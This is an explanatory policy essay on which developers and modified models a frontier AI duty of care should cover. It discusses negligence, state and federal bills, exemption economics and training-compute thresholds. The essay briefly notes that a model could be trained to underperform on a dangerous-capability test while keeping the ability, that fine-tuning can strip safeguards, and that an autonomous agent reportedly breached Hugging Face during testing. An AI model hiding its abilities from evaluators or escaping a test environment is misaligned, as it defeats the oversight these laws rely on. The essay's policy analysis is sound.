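# Which developers and modified models a frontier AI duty of care should cover

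## What a frontier AI duty of care is, and why it needs a scope clause

A frontier AI duty of care is a legal obligation on developers of the most capable AI models to take reasonable care that those models do not cause, or help someone cause, certain severe harms. Lawmakers usually have in mind mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack that disables critical infrastructure. The obligation takes its name and most of its content from negligence law, which already requires drivers, doctors and manufacturers to take reasonable care not to hurt the people their actions might affect.

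In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which included a duty of this kind, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that rely on publication and incident reporting, and Illinois's law also adds audits. In September 2026 news emerged that US senators were negotiating a federal duty of care.

Any such statute needs a scope clause to specify which persons and models it covers. The clause is unusually hard to write for AI because the firm that trains a model is often not the one that modifies, sells or uses it.

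### Negligence and reasonable care

Someone who sues in negligence must show, roughly, that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. Duty concerns whether the defendant had to take any care to protect this sort of victim, while breach concerns whether the defendant's conduct was good enough.

A defendant breaches the duty by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the care that a reasonable person in the same position, with the knowledge and skill the position calls for, would have taken. The test is objective, so a developer who sincerely believed a model to be harmless can still be in breach. If no reasonable precaution would have caught the problem, the developer may not be in breach even if the model did terrible damage.

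Judge Learned Hand put the idea into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Let B be the burden of a precaution, L the size of the loss, and P the probability of the loss that the precaution would remove. Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

B < P × L.

Suppose an extra round of safety testing costs $200,000 and would cut the chance of a $500 million harm by one in a thousand. The expected saving is $500,000, more than the test costs, so skipping it is careless. Courts treat this comparison as a guide and seldom do the calculation. For AI, the probability of harm is hard to estimate because there is no track record of AI-enabled catastrophes. A court would more likely look at what other developers do, published standards and expert testimony.

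Negligence law already applies to AI developers, so a special statute needs justification. The usual one is that a lawsuit comes after the injury, and a company that had caused a catastrophe probably could not pay for the damage. Negligence law also leaves a gap, because courts are cautious about holding a defendant liable for a stranger's deliberate crime, such as a terrorist's misuse of a model. A legislature can settle this in advance by specifying who owes the duty and which harms they must guard against.

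SB 1047, archived in AGORA's public collection of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), placed the duty on the developer of a "covered model", meaning a model large and costly enough for the bill to apply. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol whose protections would meet its duty of reasonable care. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

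The definition of critical harm also narrowed the duty. It covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, very costly cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, certain crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

### How care differs from disclosure

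SB 1047 also included requirements for audits, annual compliance statements and incident reports. Most later laws kept some of these requirements but dropped the underlying duty of care.

California's SB 53 is the clearest case. It requires large developers to publish a yearly framework describing how they identify and mitigate catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Illinois set a shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours and added a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

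Suppose a developer's published framework includes one modest test of whether its model can help design a pathogen. The developer runs the test as described, publishes the result, passes its audit and reports every incident on time. Someone then uses the model to make a pathogen, relying on a capability that a better test would have revealed. The developer has very likely complied with its disclosure duties, but under a duty of care it would still have to explain why a reasonable developer would have stopped at that one test.

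The contrast is somewhat less stark in practice, because Illinois requires a large developer to implement and comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek penalties if it does not. The framework therefore has some force as a rule of conduct, although the developer writes it. Morrison Foerster notes that the act expressly disclaims any private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue under it.

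One advantage of disclosure laws is that a missed deadline is easy to prove, whereas the meaning of "reasonable" is open to argument. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable steps when it reported on the Senate negotiations in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Disclosure laws and a duty of care can also support each other, because published frameworks create a record of what careful developers do, which a court can use to judge breach.

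New York's RAISE Act shows how easily these categories can be confused. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum classifies this prohibition as strict liability, but strict liability applies regardless of fault, and a test of unreasonable risk is much closer to negligence. The act as amended in 2026 follows SB 53 in requiring publication and reporting.

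### How a model is made and released

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the process of adjusting these weights. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text and other data, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is called the training compute, and most scope clauses rely on it. The result is a foundation model, which is trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks.

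Further training then shapes the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights using a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as medical notes or polite answers to customers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rates the attempts (for example, by whether the code ran or which answer a human preferred), and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Either method can add abilities or weaken safeguards, and fine-tuning can weaken them for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

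In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of a strong model and trains another, usually smaller, model to reproduce them. The developer doesn't need the strong model's weights, only enough of its outputs, and the new model can gain much of the strong model's ability with far less training compute.

Someone can also change what a model does without changing its weights. SB 1047's term "post-training modification" covered fine-tuning as well as giving the model access to tools or data, removing its safeguards, and building it into other software.

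The method of release determines how much control the developer keeps. A developer that offers its model through an interface keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights (an open-weight model) lets anyone download, run and modify them, and cannot recall the copies. Developers use some models only internally. SB 53 and the Illinois act require large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use, because a model can do damage before it is released.

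### One supply chain, four parties

Imagine a company called Alder trains a large model, tests it for dangerous chemistry knowledge, trains it to refuse requests in that area, and publishes the weights. A small firm, Birch, downloads them and fine-tunes the model on chemistry papers, which unintentionally removes most of the refusals. A third company, Cedar, builds Birch's version into a research assistant with web search and sells subscriptions. One subscriber uses the assistant to work out how to make a nerve agent, and people die.

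Criminal law deals with the subscriber, but that leaves open who else should be responsible. Alder, the original developer, supplied most of the capability and had the money and expertise to test for this kind of misuse, but its own version of the model would have refused. Birch, the modifier, made the change that mattered but may not have known how to test for the consequences. Cedar did no training, but it controlled the accounts and the search tool, and it was the only one of the three that could have noticed what the subscriber was typing.

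Each company can plausibly argue that one of the others was at fault. If a statute only required "AI companies" to take reasonable care, a court would have to decide who was responsible after the deaths, and until then none of the three would know how much testing or monitoring the law required of it. Small changes to the story would also change who seems responsible. If Alder had kept the weights and offered the model through an interface, it could have monitored Birch's fine-tuning and Cedar's traffic. If Birch had distilled a new model from Alder's outputs, that model would have behaved much like Alder's without being a modified copy of it.

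The statutes so far mainly cover whoever trains the model. SB 1047 defined a developer as whoever initially trains a covered model or fine-tunes an existing one on a sufficient scale, and it required the original developer to take care over specified modified copies too. SB 53 and the Illinois act apply to those who train a frontier model or initiate its training. Cedar has no duties under any of the three definitions, and Birch probably has none unless its fine-tuning was very large.

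Some current proposals do not yet specify which developers they cover. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal AI charters would give companies a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks, but it does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether Birch or Cedar would need a charter.

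### The two errors

A scope clause can go wrong by covering people who pose little risk or by missing people who pose a lot.

The first error does harm even under a duty of care, because legislatures attach specific requirements to the duty. SB 1047 would have required a written protocol, a yearly outside audit and a compliance statement signed by a senior officer. These cost about the same whether or not the model is dangerous, and they would stop a student from fine-tuning a small model to sort medical notes. A bare duty would ask much less of the student, because reasonable care depends on the risk. Ordinary negligence law already binds everyone, and the student satisfies it by doing almost nothing. But a small modifier who cannot tell what a court would consider reasonable may still give up. A regulator with thousands of harmless developers on its list also has less time for the dangerous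 ones.

The second error can occur even in a bill that responds to a specific event. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) compares the bill's definitions with that breach. The bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents outside red-teaming or other structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so on a plain reading the bill's incident rules would not have covered it.

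Leaving a developer out of a federal statute is more serious when the statute also stops states from regulating that developer. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced, covers only developers above a training-compute threshold. Section 9(b), quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If a court read "developers" there to include those below the threshold, a dangerous developer below it would escape both the federal rules and any new state rules in those areas. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, published a revised outline on 19 November 2026 that would preserve more protective state laws, which would remove most of the problem.

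If the clause uses a single cut-off, reducing one of the two errors increases the other. Raising the cut-off exempts more developers, both harmless and dangerous, and lowering it covers more of both. To reduce both errors at once, a drafter needs a measure that follows risk more closely.

### The laws and bills in December 2026

The table shows where each measure stood in early December 2026. "Duty of care" here means a general obligation to take reasonable care against severe harm.

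| Measure | Main dates | Position | Duty of care? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | In force | Not as such | Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| SB 1047 (California) | Veto in September 2024 | Dead | Yes | Reasonable care, plus a safety protocol, audits and incident reports |
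| SB 53 (California) | Signature on 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | No | Publication, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signature in December 2025; amendments in 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | No, as amended | Publication and incident reports |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signature on 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | No | Publication, incident reports, independent audits |
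| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduction on 23 July 2026 | Pending; sponsor revising it | No | Incident reports, audits, safety assessments; emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary |

The EU AI Act fits the scheme least well. Its obligation to mitigate systemic risk governs conduct directly, so it is closer to a duty of care than anything in SB 53. But the European Commission enforces the obligation through fines, and the act gives injured people no negligence claim.

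No federal frontier AI bill has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracker's record from September, shows that the bill was sent to two House committees the day it was introduced, with no action after that. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bill's audit and reporting duties and a power to suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan has so far gone ahead with her revision without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Lieu wants the Kill Switch bill passed before the Congress ends, but it was still in committee in late November.

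The Senate talks are the closest federal counterpart to SB 1047. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. These developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Days later, Reuters added that the Commerce Secretary might gain the power to demand proof of reasonable steps. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted on 14 September that the negotiators had published no text, so the scope of the duty is known only from aides' descriptions. Around the same time, President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI.

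Other members of Congress prefer liability without a general duty of care. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As described, this liability would apply whether or not the developer was careful, which looks more like strict liability than negligence.

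AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus on which ideas could reach final legislation. The leading proposals on its list were safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency rules, and the list did not mention a duty of care. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, when the present Congress ends. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

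## Whether to limit the duty to the largest developers

Negligence law applies to everyone, regardless of size. Under California's Civil Code, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis of an early version of SB 1047, lists this rule among the existing laws the bill would add to. Negligence law requires more care as the danger rises, so it requires almost none for a model that sorts medical notes but a great deal for one that might help someone build a pathogen.

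A statutory threshold adds a cutoff to this sliding scale. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have imposed its full set of duties on a developer above both figures and none on a developer just below either one. Ordinary negligence law would still have bound the smaller developer, but without statutory instructions on what to test or when to hold a model back.

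### The case for a threshold

The most familiar argument for exempting small firms concerns fixed costs. Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, writes the cost of complying with a regulation as

Total cost = FC + f(size),

where FC is a fixed part that every firm pays and f(size) grows with the firm. The fixed part weighs more heavily on a small firm because it has less output to spread it over. The benefits of regulation, meanwhile, tend to grow in proportion to size, so below some size the cost exceeds the benefit. Much of what SB 1047 required, such as the safety protocol and the yearly audit, had a large fixed component.

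Bradford is cautious about applying his model in practice. Setting and enforcing the exemption threshold also costs money, so an exemption may or may not be worthwhile in a given case. Small firms can sometimes hire a compliance contractor who spreads the cost over many clients, as they do with standardised pension plans. If outside testers sold a standard safety evaluation for AI models, the fixed-cost argument for exempting small developers would weaken.

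State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, relied more on where he thought the danger lay. He told the committee that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with training compute. The largest models at the time had probably been trained with about 10^25 operations, and safety tests on them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. He argued that testing before release became prudent past 10^26. He acknowledged that performance on any single task is harder to predict from compute than average performance is. This is the weak point in his argument, because help with a pathogen is a single task.

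Wiener also wanted small firms to know whether the bill covered them. In its announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Systems*, his office promised that the bill's duties would not apply to startups with less powerful models. He repeated the promise at a town hall, where he announced that he would add the $100 million cost test. The AI policy publication Transformer covered the event in *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. A startup well below the threshold would have known that the state did not require it to undergo an audit. It would have been less certain about lawsuits, since it could still be liable for negligence.

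Limiting the duty to a few developers would also make it easier to enforce. The early version of SB 1047 would have set up a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certifications and advise the attorney general on possible violations. The division could have reviewed each certification far more carefully if it received ten than if it received ten thousand.

### Newsom's veto and the replies

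In his veto message, Governor Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", when "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", but he gave no example of a dangerous small model. He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Together, these objections amount to a preference for rules based on how people use AI.

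Industry groups had made the same argument months earlier. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis quoted a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which said that equating size with risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow.

The argument conflates two kinds of small model. One is a general-purpose model that matches an older frontier model with less compute because training has become more efficient. The other is a specialised model, perhaps trained on viral genomes, that is dangerous in one field. A drafter can cover specialised models with a separate, lower threshold, as President Biden's 2023 executive order did for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Efficiency gains are harder to handle because they make any fixed threshold less effective over time.

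An early version of SB 1047 tried to catch capable small models by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. The committee complained that this test was unclear because nobody knew who would choose the benchmarks. The test would also have given small developers less certainty than Wiener had promised them.

In responding to the veto, neither Senator Wiener nor the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, addressed whether a small model could be as dangerous as a large one. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from his office, Wiener protested that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to amend the bill, and that the veto left companies building extremely powerful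 technology with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety.

Other supporters didn't believe Newsom. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a broader bill, and noted that Newsom had recently worried about the bill's "chilling effect". Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who defended separate rules for the most expensive models, partly because exempting cheaper ones makes it easier for startups to enter the market. He also quotes Michael Cohen, who suggested starting with large models and extending the rules later.

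Suspicions about Newsom's motives don't settle whether his argument was right, but Cohen's suggestion partly answers it. If small models are dangerous too, that is a reason to add rules for them, whereas the veto left both large and small models without a statutory duty. The argument justifies a veto only if the partial law would have been worse than no law, presumably because people would have relaxed and stopped pressing for a better one, and Newsom offered no evidence that they would.

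His preference for regulating uses drew more substantial replies. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, another sponsor, had pointed out at the town hall that the worst uses are already crimes, and that another prohibition would not deter a terrorist organisation. Mowshowitz argued that people can quickly turn a generally capable model to almost any purpose, and that once a developer has published the weights, nobody can enforce limits on use. These are good arguments for placing a duty on developers as well as users, but they don't justify limiting that duty to models above a particular size.

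Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to choose them to suit a policy's purpose. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which covers only developers of models above 10^26 operations. He had evidently come to accept a size threshold, at least in a law that mainly requires disclosure.

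### The economics of exemptions

Economists can give more specific advice on where to set a threshold than to exempt small firms. As an invented example, suppose complying with a statute costs every AI developer a fixed $2 million a year. For each business customer a developer serves, the required precautions reduce the expected harm to other people from $1,000 to $600 a year. Compliance therefore avoids $400 of expected harm per customer each year.

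| Customers | Harm avoided | Compliance cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.4 million | $2 million | −$1.6 million |
| 5,000 | $2 million | $2 million | 0 |
| 50,000 | $20 million | $2 million | $18 million |

On Bradford's reasoning, the legislature should exempt developers with fewer than 5,000 customers. But the calculation assumes that firms stay the same size whatever the law does. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, drops that assumption and finds that firms can fall into three groups. The most productive stay large and comply, the least productive would have been small anyway, and some in between hold their output at exactly the exempt level to avoid the cost of complying. Some rules in France begin at 50 employees, and Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, report that many firms there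 have exactly 49.

It is tempting to count this shrinking as a pure loss. However, regulated firms still cause some harm, so a firm that shrinks to escape regulation may end up causing less harm in total. Let h_R be the harm per customer with the precautions and h_N the harm without them. Let q_R be the number of customers a firm would serve if it complied, and q_E the exempt number. Shrinking reduces total harm when

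h_R × q_R > h_N × q_E.

In the example, a developer that stops at 5,000 customers causes $5 million of expected harm. If it would otherwise have complied and served 7,000, it would have caused $4.2 million, so stopping at 5,000 increases expected harm by $0.8 million. If it would otherwise have complied and served 10,000, it would have caused $6 million, so stopping at 5,000 reduces expected harm by $1 million.

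The developer that matters most is the one just indifferent between complying and shrinking to become exempt. If it shrinks, it saves $2 million in compliance costs but loses $2 million in profit from the customers it turns away. These cancel out, so only the change in harm counts. Compliance costs still help determine which firms are in this position, but Kaplow shows that higher costs can raise or lower the best exemption. The best exemption can even be zero, however expensive compliance is, if unregulated output does so much harm that society would be better off without it.

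Kaplow also points out that small firms often can't pay damages and have less reputation to lose. Exempting them therefore removes regulation from the firms that lawsuits deter least. Size matters less for an AI catastrophe, which could bankrupt a large developer too, but it still matters for harms that a large company could pay for and a startup could not.

Harmful activity may also move to exempt firms. Kaplow cites American research suggesting that air quality worsened as production shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited. A large AI developer might likewise leave a risky project to a small affiliate. The early version of SB 1047 partly addressed this risk by instructing courts to look past corporate structures that affiliated companies had set up to purposely and unreasonably limit liability.

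Kaplow's model only partly fits frontier AI. It measures a firm's size by its output, while SB 1047 measured the compute and money that went into a model. A developer can stay under a compute threshold and still serve a hundred million people. In Kaplow's model, shrinking to escape the law is sometimes worthwhile because output drops. Training a smaller AI model to escape the law may not reduce output, and it reduces harm only if the smaller model is less dangerous.

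On the other hand, Kaplow assumes that, under the same rules, a unit of output from a small firm is as harmful as one from a large firm. If severe risk is concentrated in the most capable models, exempting small developers would do less harm than his model implies. Whether to exempt them therefore depends largely on how dangerous small models can be, which is the factual question Newsom raised.

### What an exempt developer still owes

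An exempt developer still owes ordinary care. The early version of SB 1047 made this explicit by providing that its duties added to those under other laws and relieved nobody of them. Someone injured by an exempt developer's model could still sue for negligence.

A person injured by an exempt developer's model would lose one shortcut for proving breach of duty. In many American states, violating a safety statute counts as a breach, or at least creates a presumption of one. A developer the statute does not cover cannot violate it, so the claimant has to show from scratch what a reasonable developer would have done. Ordinary negligence law also does not require the developer to file a safety protocol before release.

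The developer might go further and argue that its exemption shows it owed less care. On this view, the legislature weighed the risks of small models against the cost of precautions and decided the precautions weren't worth it. The argument has some force if lawmakers said they exempted small models because they thought them safe, and a defendant could quote Wiener's remark about "less potent" models. But lawmakers also exempt firms because audits have fixed costs and regulators have limited time. Those reasons have no bearing on whether a particular developer should have tested a particular model.

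American courts generally treat compliance with a statute as evidence of care but not conclusive proof. An exempt developer has a weaker argument, since it had no statutory standard to comply with. Still, a judge could give the exemption some weight. A drafter can prevent this by adding one sentence to the act stating that an exemption is not evidence of reasonable care.

### A duty without a size limit

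Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 imposes two AI duties of care and, unlike SB 1047, applies them regardless of the developer's size. Its full title is *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act* (2026), abbreviated TRUMP AMERICA AI.

Section 101 requires each developer of an AI chatbot to take reasonable care in designing, developing and operating it, to prevent and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harms to users. The definition of a chatbot excludes narrow tools that can't discuss topics beyond a specified purpose, but it includes a general chatbot made by one person. The omission of a size test looks deliberate, because the draft's general definitions include a "covered entity" that meets thresholds set by the Federal Trade Commission, such as annual revenue above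 $500 million, and section 101 does not use the term.

Section 711 is wider. A developer is liable if it fails to take reasonable care over an AI system's design, instructions or warnings, and that failure is a proximate cause of harm. "Developer" means anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, even for personal use. Someone who writes a spam filter for their own inbox is therefore a developer, though in practice they would have to do very little to meet the duty, because the filter can hardly hurt anyone else.

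In the nerve-agent story, section 101 would not protect the people who died, because they weren't users of the chatbot. Their families could try to sue Alder, and probably Birch and Cedar, under section 711. They would have to show that a company's carelessness was a proximate cause of the deaths, which is difficult when a stranger has committed a crime in between.

Section 101 could bring back fixed costs because it requires the Federal Trade Commission to write minimum safeguards for chatbots. A general duty of reasonable care adjusts to the risk without anyone specifying how, but a list of required safeguards adjusts only if the Commission shortens it for small or low-risk developers.

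The Blackburn draft uses the 10^26 figure to determine who must join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of systems above that figure would have to join and hand over code, training data or model weights on request, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. Limiting the programme to large models addresses the fixed-cost argument, while the duty of care still covers small developers. This only partly resolves one of Newsom's worries, because a small company with a dangerous biology model would owe reasonable care under section 711 but would not have to enter the testing programme before release.

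## Setting a threshold on training compute

Blackburn's testing programme, SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU AI Act all use training compute to determine whom they cover. In the scoping chapter of their report for Governor Newsom, Bommasani and colleagues sort the measures drafters could use into four kinds. They suggest comparing them on how early a developer can know the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it.

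| What the law measures | Example | When the developer knows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Number of employees | At any time | Small firms can build powerful models |
| The cost of building the model | Training compute | Roughly, before training | Weak guide to risk |
| The model's abilities | Score on a hacking test | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
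| The model's impact | Number of users | After release | Developers of open-weight models may not know |

The default advice is to pick the measure that matches the law's purpose. For a duty of care against severe misuse, that would be the model's abilities. But compute is the more practical measure, which is largely why lawmakers have preferred it.

### How to estimate training compute

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a "dense" model, every parameter (each of the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) takes part in processing every token. The standard estimate for a dense model is

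training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, predicting takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cite this as an advantage of compute, because one number replaces separate limits on model size and data.

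Training a dense model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. Training a model with a trillion parameters on the same data would take 1.2 × 10^26, which is above it. Training the smaller model on 35 trillion tokens would also exceed the threshold.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, the estimate uses only the parameters active for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used only 100 billion of them at a time, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and a regulator who used the total parameter count would get a figure ten times too high. Different tokens pass through different experts, so the lower figure already includes the training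 of all of them. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) criticizes the policies she reviewed because none specified how to count training operations for these models. She recommends including the operations spent on every expert, not just those active when the model answers a question.

A developer can also estimate its training compute from its hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 25,000 of these chips would need about 21 weeks to reach 10^26 operations. A real training run would take longer because its chips run well below full speed.

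### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate compute before training begins. Large runs cost so much that companies plan them carefully, and the plan contains the numbers used in the formula. An early estimate matters for a law like SB 1047, whose first duties would have applied before training.

Compute is also hard to fake. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability the test was meant to detect. But Heim and Koessler point out that using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model, so a developer who stays under the threshold this way also reduces the risk.

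Outsiders can check compute without seeing the weights or the training data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how a cloud company could estimate the total compute a customer has used, which sets an upper limit on the compute used in any single training run. If the total is below 10^26 operations, the customer can't have crossed the threshold on that company's machines. A higher total doesn't establish that the customer crossed it, because the customer may have run many small jobs or used the chips to serve a finished model. The method also requires a cloud company, and some large developers own their data centres.

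Finally, capability has risen with training compute, as Wiener argued. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as training compute rises. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, although small models sometimes beat large ones. If dangerous abilities appear first in the leading models, a compute threshold should cover those models.

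### Why it is a weak guide to risk

The argument for a compute threshold rests on three claims: more training compute reduces a model's prediction error, lower error makes the model more capable, and greater capability makes it more dangerous. Scaling laws directly support only the first claim.

A model's abilities can appear abruptly as training compute increases. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, gives the example of arithmetic, on which early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training passed about 2 × 10^22 operations, when scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. But as the article points out, all-or-nothing success is often what matters. Someone trying to make a pathogen, for example, needs a method that works. The danger also depends on things outside the model, such as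 how many people want to misuse it and how good the defences are.

Hooker, who headed a research lab at the AI company Cohere, thinks the relationship is too unstable to support a fixed threshold. One of her examples is Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. She also reports that the best score on one public leaderboard by a model with under 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from about 39% to 77%.

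These examples are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than they appear, because they compare model sizes rather than training compute. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes exactly as much compute as one with 48 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens. A small model that beats a large one may simply have been trained on more data. Still, Hooker attributes much of the improvement to better data and methods, which a count of operations does not measure.

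Her other objections don't depend on model size. Two models can have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training. Training compute also doesn't measure what a model gains after training. A finished model often does better if it can reason at length, search for information or make many attempts and keep the best. According to published estimates, some improvements made after pretraining help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

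*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that compute thresholds could fail because a user could give a model below the threshold enough extra compute at inference to match one above it. Counting that extra compute toward the threshold would not work well, since the total would depend on how each user runs the model. Heim and Koessler doubt that such techniques can make up for a gap of several orders of magnitude, and suggest setting the threshold about one order of magnitude lower as a buffer. They wrote in 2024, before models that reason at length became standard, so their doubt should carry somewhat less weight now.

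Specialised models are even harder to cover, because a dangerous one can fall below any plausible general threshold. Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes one. Researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, and set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly.

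President Biden's executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. Hooker reports that one model soon exceeded it sixfold without seeming much more dangerous than its predecessors. She adds that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, so they would use it only as a first filter. A developer above the threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results would determine which safeguards the developer needed. The law could require some precautions from the start, such as strong security for the weights, but the developer could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

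Their general principle is that a cruder measure should trigger requirements that are cheaper and easier to reverse. A developer wrongly given a duty to notify loses little money, but one wrongly forbidden to release a model could lose hundreds of millions of dollars.

A duty of reasonable care fits this scheme quite well. Once competent tests show that a model adds little to anyone's ability to cause severe harm, reasonable care requires few further safeguards. This partly answers Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions. The bill's yearly audit fits less well, because it would have been required whatever the tests showed.

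Heim and Koessler also say that tort law, which includes negligence, should not depend on compute thresholds. On a strict reading, they object to any duty of care that uses a compute test to define its scope. But their concern is liability after an injury. A drafter can address this concern by applying the threshold only to the statute's extra duties and leaving ordinary negligence claims intact, as the early version of SB 1047 did.

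*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that compute could matter in those claims too, because a court might treat it as evidence of whether a harm was foreseeable. A developer that trains a model with far more compute than its last one has reason to expect new abilities, and would find it harder to argue that they were unforeseeable. A court could use this evidence even if no statute set a compute threshold.

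### The lines at 10^26 and 10^25

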